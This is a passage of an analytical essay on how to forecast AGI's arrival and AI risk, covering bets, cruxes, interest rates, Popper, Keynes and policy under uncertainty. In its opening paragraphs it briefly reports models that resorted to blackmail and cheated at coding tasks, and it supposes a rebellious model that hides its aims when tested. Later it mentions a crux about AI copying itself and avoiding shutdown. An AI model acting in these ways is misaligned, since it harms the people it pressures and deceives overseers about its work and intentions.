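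Yudkowsky and Soares list behaviour by existing models that they think fits the theory. One model resorted to blackmail, another cheated at coding tasks, and Grok praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also do these things, so the cases fit human motives better than alien ones. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting anything. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is weak evidence, since companies train their models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare that to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office, which is logically possible but not something anyone should suspect without specific evidence.

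In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply, S.K. cites some behaviour that is harder to call human, such as the obsession with spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed. S.K. also points out that no existing model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model that wanted to rebel would gain nothing by trying now. Such a model may well be able to detect when researchers are testing it.

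This is a fair explanation of why the theory doesn't predict open revolt by chatbots. But if models behave well today whether the theory is true or false, their good behaviour can neither refute nor support it, even over years. S.K. also can't treat the spirals as evidence for the theory while treating their absence from other models as no evidence against it. S.K. can claim at most a likelihood ratio slightly above one for each odd behaviour and slightly below one for each model without any.

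Defenders of Yudkowsky also reply that the charge applies equally to his opponents. If people who expect disaster and people who expect AI to turn out well predict the same next five years, neither group can refute the other in that time. This is correct, and it is a good reason for neither group to be nearly certain. But Yudkowsky is nearly certain, so the reply helps him less than it helps someone who puts the risk at 10%.

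The other reply is that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. An amateur who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. The amateur can predict this because people have watched such programs win thousands of games, but there is no such record for a superintelligence.

None of this concerns when AGI will arrive. The truth of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is built soon or in 2130, and a reader could accept all of the Mechanize essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and still expect AGI in 2028. The charge of unfalsifiability also fails against the best-known short timeline, because *AI 2027* made dated predictions about the years before takeoff that critics have been able to check. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, one participant mentions an 8:1 bet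 with Kokotajlo that *AI 2027* won't prove as accurate as his previous forecast.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

A bet can test a disagreement about a distant event early, if the two sides also disagree about something that will happen sooner. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued about how abruptly AI would become powerful. They agreed to bet on a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and Christiano wrote down the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

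Christiano gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad would win a gold medal under the usual time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump to superhuman AI, from 30% to 50%.

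On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025) quotes the conditions in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that Christiano confirmed the result and that the related prediction market paid out.

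Yudkowsky won, but he had given an AI gold medal only twice the probability that Christiano did, so the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, and Christiano's 8% was close to the experts' figure in the 2022 tournament. The public did better than either man on a play-money market, which stood at 58% in early 2022 until one trader, who thought the price absurdly high, pushed it down to 40%.

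Christiano listed most of the bet's weaknesses himself. It tested his hunch about a field in which he had never worked, there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and theorem proving had attracted little investment. So the result had little bearing on the two men's real disagreement, which was whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. A former jury member of a similar contest pointed out that luck mattered too, because in some years the problems suit a computer so well that a specialised program might win gold even if it could not solve the hardest one.

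Even these terms could be misread. On the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had to explain that he meant an AI built before the 2025 contest, whereas Yudkowsky had at one point said the ability would exist by the end of that year. The result was also mostly unsurprising by the time it came. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written shortly before the 2025 contest, noted that a specialised Google system had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. A gold medal in 2025 showed much less about the following year than one in 2022 would have.

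Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for other bets. Yudkowsky suggested several outcomes he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the end of the world. Christiano was willing, but saw that it would be very hard for Yudkowsky to win before 2045 "unless the world ends". Long bets also tie up money. The trader who sold at 58% remarked that the stake would be stuck for years, and a market on AGI by 2100 would tie up a stake for a lifetime.

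### Conditional questions

When Christiano promised to move from 25% to 40%, he was saying what he would believe if a particular thing happened. Forecasters can answer conditional questions like this now, long before anyone knows the outcome for 2040 or 2100.

A person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Christiano gave a gold medal an 8% chance. If a medal would have raised his probability from 25% to 40%, its absence had to lower it to about 23.7%, a drop of only 1.3 percentage points, because 0.08 × 40 + 0.92 × 23.7 ≈ 25.

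A better question is one on which the two sides disagree more evenly, such as whether, by the end of 2029, an AI system will learn an unfamiliar office job over several weeks as well as a new employee does. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Chance that AI learns the job | AGI by 2050 if it does | AGI by 2050 if it doesn't | AGI by 2050 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 60% | 80% | 40% | 64% |
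| Late forecaster | 20% | 60% | 20% | 28% |

The two forecasters are 36 percentage points apart today. Sixteen of those points come from disagreeing about whether AI will learn the job, so either result will leave them 20 points apart. To an onlooker, success would be 3-to-1 evidence for the early forecaster, and failure would be 2-to-1 evidence for the late one. This test is much better balanced than AGI by 2030 was for Ana and Ben.

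A question whose answer would bring two people's views closer together in this way is a crux. The method's weakness is that people can easily promise to change their beliefs. When the result comes, they may find reasons why it doesn't count, and nobody learns whether they would have kept their promise about the opposite result.

### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI and asked them to find the cruxes of their disagreement. In such an adversarial collaboration, opponents design the tests jointly so that neither side can complain about the choice of questions afterwards. Rosenberg and colleagues later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

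The "concerned" group, all of them experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Each participant gave conditional forecasts for possible cruxes that would have answers by 2030. One of the most promising was whether testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

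Neither group moved far towards the other during the project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that one of the best short-run cruxes could be expected to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. So although the participants had every chance to find a question that would settle the matter by 2030, they expected to keep disagreeing almost as much as before.

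Part of this result comes from measuring in percentage points. A sceptic who raised their estimate tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, would still be nearly nineteen points below the concerned group. Some of the updates would look larger if measured as ratios. The study also had only 22 participants, and the organisers had picked them because they disagreed.

The study is about danger from AI, and the two groups hardly differed on when advanced AI would arrive. Both thought there was around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. Their estimates of the risk were also closer over longer periods. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. For these sceptics, at least, much of the disagreement was about how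 soon a catastrophe might happen.

A dispute about when AGI will arrive should have better short-run cruxes than one about whether it will kill people, because progress before 2030 bears directly on the date. Those cruxes may still be too weak to settle forecasts for 2100, and Clara and David have no short-run cruxes at all.

### Reciprocal scoring

Tournament organisers can't pay people in 2026 for correct forecasts about 2100. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others proposed a way round this called reciprocal scoring. Each person predicts what a separate group of good forecasters will say, and the organisers reward whoever comes closest. They hope that the best way to guess what other careful people will conclude is to think hard about the question itself.

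Karger and his colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. People rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcome correctly. The 2022 tournament then used the method for its long-range questions.

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for guessing a group's answers, works only as well as that group. Suppose a participant thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2050 but expects the superforecasters to say 25%. The participant scores best by writing 25%. If everyone reasons like that, the group will agree closely on a number that few of its members believe, and their agreement will look like evidence that the number is right.

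In the tournament, the superforecasters thought an Olympiad gold medal very unlikely, so under reciprocal scoring a participant who correctly expected one would have scored best by not saying so. Organisers can't fix this by choosing a group with a good short-range record, because the tournament found no clear link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about 2100. Reciprocal scoring can discourage careless answers about the distant future, but it can't show whether a careful consensus is right.

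### What interest rates imply

Bond traders risk money on the next thirty years, so their prices may reveal what they expect of AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued this in a forum post and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). If people expect AI to make them far richer, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If they expect AI to kill them, they have no reason to save. Either way, lenders will want a higher real (after-inflation) interest rate. The test therefore works even for people who disagree about how dangerous AI will be, as long as they agree about when it will arrive.

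A simplified calculation shows how large the effect should be. Let ρ be the yearly rate at which people discount the future out of impatience, g the ordinary growth rate of spending, and p the probability that AGI arrives before a loan of T years falls due. Assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. Assume too that a dollar repaid after AGI is worth nothing to the lender, who will be either enormously rich or dead. A dollar repaid in T years is then worth (1 − p) × exp(−(ρ + g)T) today, and the real interest rate is

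ρ + g + ln(1/(1 − p))/T.

The last term is what AGI adds.

| Chance of AGI before the loan falls due | Added to a ten-year rate | Added to a thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

These are upper limits, because money will probably still be worth something to a rich survivor. When Chow and his co-authors wrote, real interest rates on thirty- to fifty-year loans were low, so they concluded that either AGI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong.

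The table suggests that interest rates would rise by an obvious amount if traders gave AGI an 80% chance within ten years. A 10% chance within thirty years would add less than half a percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from the effects of government debt, ageing populations and central-bank policy. Low rates are therefore good evidence that most investors did not hold very short timelines, but they give little indication of whether investors thought AGI somewhat likely by the 2050s.

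Long-term interest rates also reflect what investors expect, and investors may not have thought about AGI at all. Someone who is sure the market is wrong can borrow cheaply for thirty years and spend the money, but few people can borrow enough to move the price of government bonds.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a deeper objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AGI only brought people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would matter less to them, as the argument requires. But AGI might bring things no one can buy today, such as a treatment that stops ageing. Then a dollar after AGI could be worth more to people than a dollar now, so they would save for later and interest rates might not rise.

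*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) later gave a reason why rates might rise even more. It assumes that income from automated labour will go to whoever controls the AI systems, and that each household's control will depend on its wealth when those systems arrive. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand. Under AI forecasts like those current at the time, the model gives one-year interest rates of 10 to 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Households in the model accept poor returns on productive capital to secure their share of the future income.

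American one-year interest rates were around 4%, before adjusting for inflation, when Maresca published. Either savers did not share the forecasts he used, or they were not behaving like the households in his model. The second explanation is quite plausible, since the model assumes that ordinary families plan for an event many of them have never considered. If more of them start to take AGI seriously, rates could rise even if AGI is no closer.

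Few bonds run for more than fifty years, so bond prices can't help anyone choose between Clara's and David's forecasts, which differ mostly about the second half of the century.

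## Whether century-scale probabilities should be stated at all

A probability for 2100 may take decades to test, and the record of forecasts that far ahead is too small to show whether a forecaster is reliable. Some critics conclude that forecasters should not give such numbers, or that governments should ignore them.

### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that nobody can predict the course of history. His target was historicism, his name for the attempt to find laws of history and foretell the future from them, as Marxists did when they predicted the end of capitalism. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the proof from Popper's 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*:

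1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore mistaken.

AGI looks like an ideal case for this argument, since it would change history and may depend on discoveries that nobody has made.

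Popper's reason for the second step is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. But someone who doesn't know the solution to a problem can still predict that people will solve it. AI Impacts didn't need to know any proofs to estimate the yearly chance that mathematicians settle an open conjecture. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the example of people who predicted television early in the twentieth century without knowing how to make a set. Its more basic objection is that Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people don't have yet. By that definition nobody has it now, but this doesn't show that such knowledge will determine any particular event.

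Popper accepted that we can predict "that certain developments will take place under certain conditions". He ruled out predictions of history only so far as new knowledge affects it. Critics of longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, took up his argument. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* summarises the researcher Max Daniel's reply that astronomers and climate scientists already make some long-run predictions. Climate is the closer comparison to AGI, because the temperature in 2100 depends partly on energy technology that nobody has invented yet. Climate scientists deal with this by giving a separate projection for each of several emissions paths.

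Popper's argument is still a good reason to be modest about predicting new methods, since it is hard to tell how far away a missing idea is without knowing what it is. This applies equally to sceptics. "No AGI before 2100" is a prediction that nobody will make the necessary discoveries in the next 74 years, so a proof that AGI's arrival can't be forecast would rule out that prediction too.

### Keynes and decisions that imply a number

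The economist John Maynard Keynes doubted that some distant events have a usable probability. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), he contrasted roulette, where anyone can work out the odds, with the price of copper twenty years ahead or the obsolescence of a new invention. For matters like these, he wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". If he is right, the evidence doesn't support any figure for the chance of AGI by 2100, so a forecaster who says 50% hasn't made a rough estimate that better data could refine.

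Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and that they behave as if they had done the calculation. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a system of retraining and benefits that it can expand quickly if AI displaces many workers, and that the system would save $20 billion if AGI arrived by 2060. The expected savings exceed the cost if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%. A minister who says the probability is unknowable, and so doesn't build the system, makes the same choice as someone who thinks the chance is below 5%.

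This doesn't prove that the minister thinks the probability is below 5%. They may distrust the $20 billion estimate or prefer to wait a year for better evidence. Even a choice based only on the odds would show only whether the minister's probability was above or below 5%. But people who decline to state a probability still have to make the decision.

### A range instead of a number

Someone who thinks a single figure is too precise can give a range. For example, they might believe that the yearly rate for AGI lies between 0.2% and 2.5% but be unable to say which rates in between are more plausible.

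| AGI by the end of | At the lowest rate | At the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 2% | 22% |
| 2060 | 7% | 57% |
| 2100 | 14% | 84% |

The range is wide, but it is still enough to make some decisions. The minister's system pays for itself if the chance of AGI is above 5%, and the whole range for 2060 is above that, so building it is the better choice. If the system would save only $1.25 billion, the chance would have to exceed 80%, and the whole range is below that, so it would not be worth building. If it would save $4 billion, the threshold is 25%, which falls inside the range. The minister would then have to consider something else, such as how badly an unprepared country would suffer, or could build a small part of the system first.

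A forecaster who gives only a range learns little from experience. Someone certain that the rate is 2.5% a year has no reason to change it after ten years without AGI, and neither has someone certain that it is 0.2%. A range built from those two views would still be 2% to 22% for the next ten years, even after a century without AGI. To learn from the wait, the forecaster has to say how plausible the different rates are. Treating every rate in the range as equally likely at the start gives a single probability again, about 59% by 2100. Giving the range alongside that figure shows how much of it comes from judgement.

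### Which objections to risk estimates apply to dates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways: by induction from similar past cases, by deduction from a trusted model, or by appeal to personal judgement. They think all three fail for forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They object only to using such forecasts in public policy, not to making them as academic work or to help with private decisions.

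Forecasters can't estimate the probability of extinction by induction because nothing like it has happened before. For AGI's arrival, they have Davidson's list of ambitious technologies and the record of mathematical conjectures, though he considered both fairly weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity is a matter of degree, so their objection applies less strongly to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

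Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of deductive risk estimates applies almost unchanged to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates small impacts to large ones. AI has no comparable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise forecasts that assume an AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, an amount that researchers can't agree on.

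Personal judgements about extinction vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero. Judgements about arrival vary much less. The median expert and the median superforecaster on the 2026 panel both said 80%, and even the contradictory answers to the two questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey implied 44% and 89%. But forecasters may agree because they share a bias. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

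They also argue that a track record can't show who is good at judging tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Telling them apart by their Brier scores would take on the order of a trillion forecasts. This is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether the risk of extinction is 1% or one in a million, but much less so for probabilities in the middle of the scale. If someone says 80% about events that happen half the time, about thirty independent questions will usually show that a person who says 50% is more accurate, though those questions would still be about something other than AGI.

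Ambiguity is a worse problem for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive than for forecasts of extinction, because extinction would be easy to recognise. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with people before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought doing well in such exams would be weak evidence that AI could replace workers.

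One reader replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. They also argue that nobody can estimate that risk reliably, so the claim needs a defence, which they promised to give in a later essay.

### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who use high risk estimates to call for restrictive policies. They argue that a democratic government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

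In *Forecasting Transformative AI: What's the Burden of Proof?* (2021), Holden Karnofsky asked whether the claim that AI will transform the world this century is so extraordinary that only overwhelming evidence could support it. He concluded that it is not, partly because of Davidson's prior of about 20% for AGI by 2100.

A forecaster who starts at 20% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 to reach 80%, or about 12 in the other direction to reach 2%. The believer and the sceptic therefore need evidence of similar strength. But if the right starting point were one in a million, the believer would need a ratio of four million, which is why most of the argument about the burden of proof is about the starting point.

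In the same series of essays, Karnofsky also argued that the present is already an unusual time. If the world economy kept growing by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 10⁷⁰ times its present size, and the galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. This is a weaker argument for AGI this century, because growth only has to slow at some point in the next 82 centuries. If each century is equally likely, the chance that it slows in this one is about 1.2%, and the cause might have nothing to do with AI.

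A person can accept both Karnofsky's standard for belief and Narayanan and Kapoor's standard for coercion. They might think AGI is more likely than not by 2100 and still want stronger evidence before a government bans anything on the basis of that forecast.

### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

A forecast of AGI can change when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies began to plan around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that didn't keep that pace expected to fall behind. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon can attract money and researchers in the same way. The companies that invest most in AI also tend to forecast the earliest dates, so their spending isn't independent evidence that the dates are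 right.

Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong by prompting restraint. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 if nobody reacts, but publishing a forecast leads to restrictions that lower that chance by half the published figure. Publishing 60% would lower the chance by 30 percentage points, to 30%, making the forecast wrong. Publishing 40% would lower it by 20 points, to 40%, making the forecast right. In practice, nobody knows how people will react. And if a warning about 2040 leads to a halt and AGI doesn't arrive by then, onlookers may never find out whether the halt prevented it or it wouldn't have arrived anyway.

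Restraint in AI development became a political issue in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate the speed of progress and for governments to cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

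The table shows how halts of different lengths would change a forecast with an otherwise constant yearly rate of 3%, assuming that a halt stops all progress and that the rate then returns to 3%.

| | AGI by the end of 2040 | AGI by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 34% | 89% |
| Halt from 2030 to 2039 | 11% | 85% |
| Halt from 2030 to 2079 | 9% | 51% |

A ten-year halt cuts the 2040 probability by two-thirds but hardly changes the figure for 2100. The fifty-year halt lowers both, but people not yet born would have to keep supporting it. The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. AGI might arrive soon after a halt if chips kept improving during it, but progress might restart slowly if experienced researchers retired and nobody replaced them.

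Suppose two people accept every figure in the table. One thinks there is a 70% chance of no halt, 20% of the short halt and 10% of the long halt, which makes AGI 84% likely by 2100. The other puts those chances at 30%, 20% and 50%, which makes it 69% likely. They disagree only about politics, specifically how likely each halt is, but to someone who saw only the totals they could seem to disagree about technology. A legislator deciding whether to support a halt also needs the separate rows, because the total already includes a guess about what legislators will do.

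### RAND's review and planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a similar reason. Decision-makers who know only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether their actions would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues also rate how robust the main signals about AGI's timing are.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Computing power is necessary for better AI but not sufficient |
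| Investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
| Scaling laws, by which models improve predictably with more computing power and data | Medium | The pattern may break if methods or measures change |
| Specific dates | Low | There is no track record, and the dates are very sensitive to assumptions |
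| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Experts in different fields disagree |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict a date. The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates therefore doesn't mean the new dates are right. It is also too high by its own criteria, because the forecasts aren't fully independent. The high rating for investment is hard to reconcile with the warning about companies that both invest and forecast. Sarma and colleagues don't rate probabilities for the whole century. Forecasts of that kind don't depend on picking the right year, but their track record is no better than that of forecasts for specific dates.

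Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of their review's text. They gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 outlines and directions, then checked and revised the drafts. They found misattributed quotations and citations of papers that didn't exist, and every co-author reviewed every reference. Some errors remain. The review repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding about experts and non-experts, and one passage describes AI Impacts' "high-level machine intelligence" with a weaker definition from another survey. People make such mistakes too, and these don't undermine the main recommendations, but the review's summaries of other work need checking against the originals.

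Sarma and colleagues mainly advise using forecasts to prepare for several scenarios instead of planning around one date. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Similarly, a government can hire people who understand AI systems and pay for independent tests of them, which would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other policies make sense only on certain timelines. Strict safety rules for the next few years assume an early date, while waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes a later one. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state these assumptions and revisit them as evidence comes in, for example if AI systems start to complete several-week software projects by themselves. They advise against letting such evidence trigger policy changes automatically, because AI has passed many remarkable milestones and it was rarely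 obvious at the time what each one meant.

Planning for several scenarios makes exact probabilities less important, but planners still need rough ones. Sarma and colleagues admit that a terrible enough outcome can seem to justify almost any spending. They tell planners to focus on scenarios that are both plausible and serious, and judging plausibility requires a rough sense of how likely a scenario is. Governments that prepare for a war over Taiwan but not for an alien invasion have made that kind of estimate, even if they never wrote it down.
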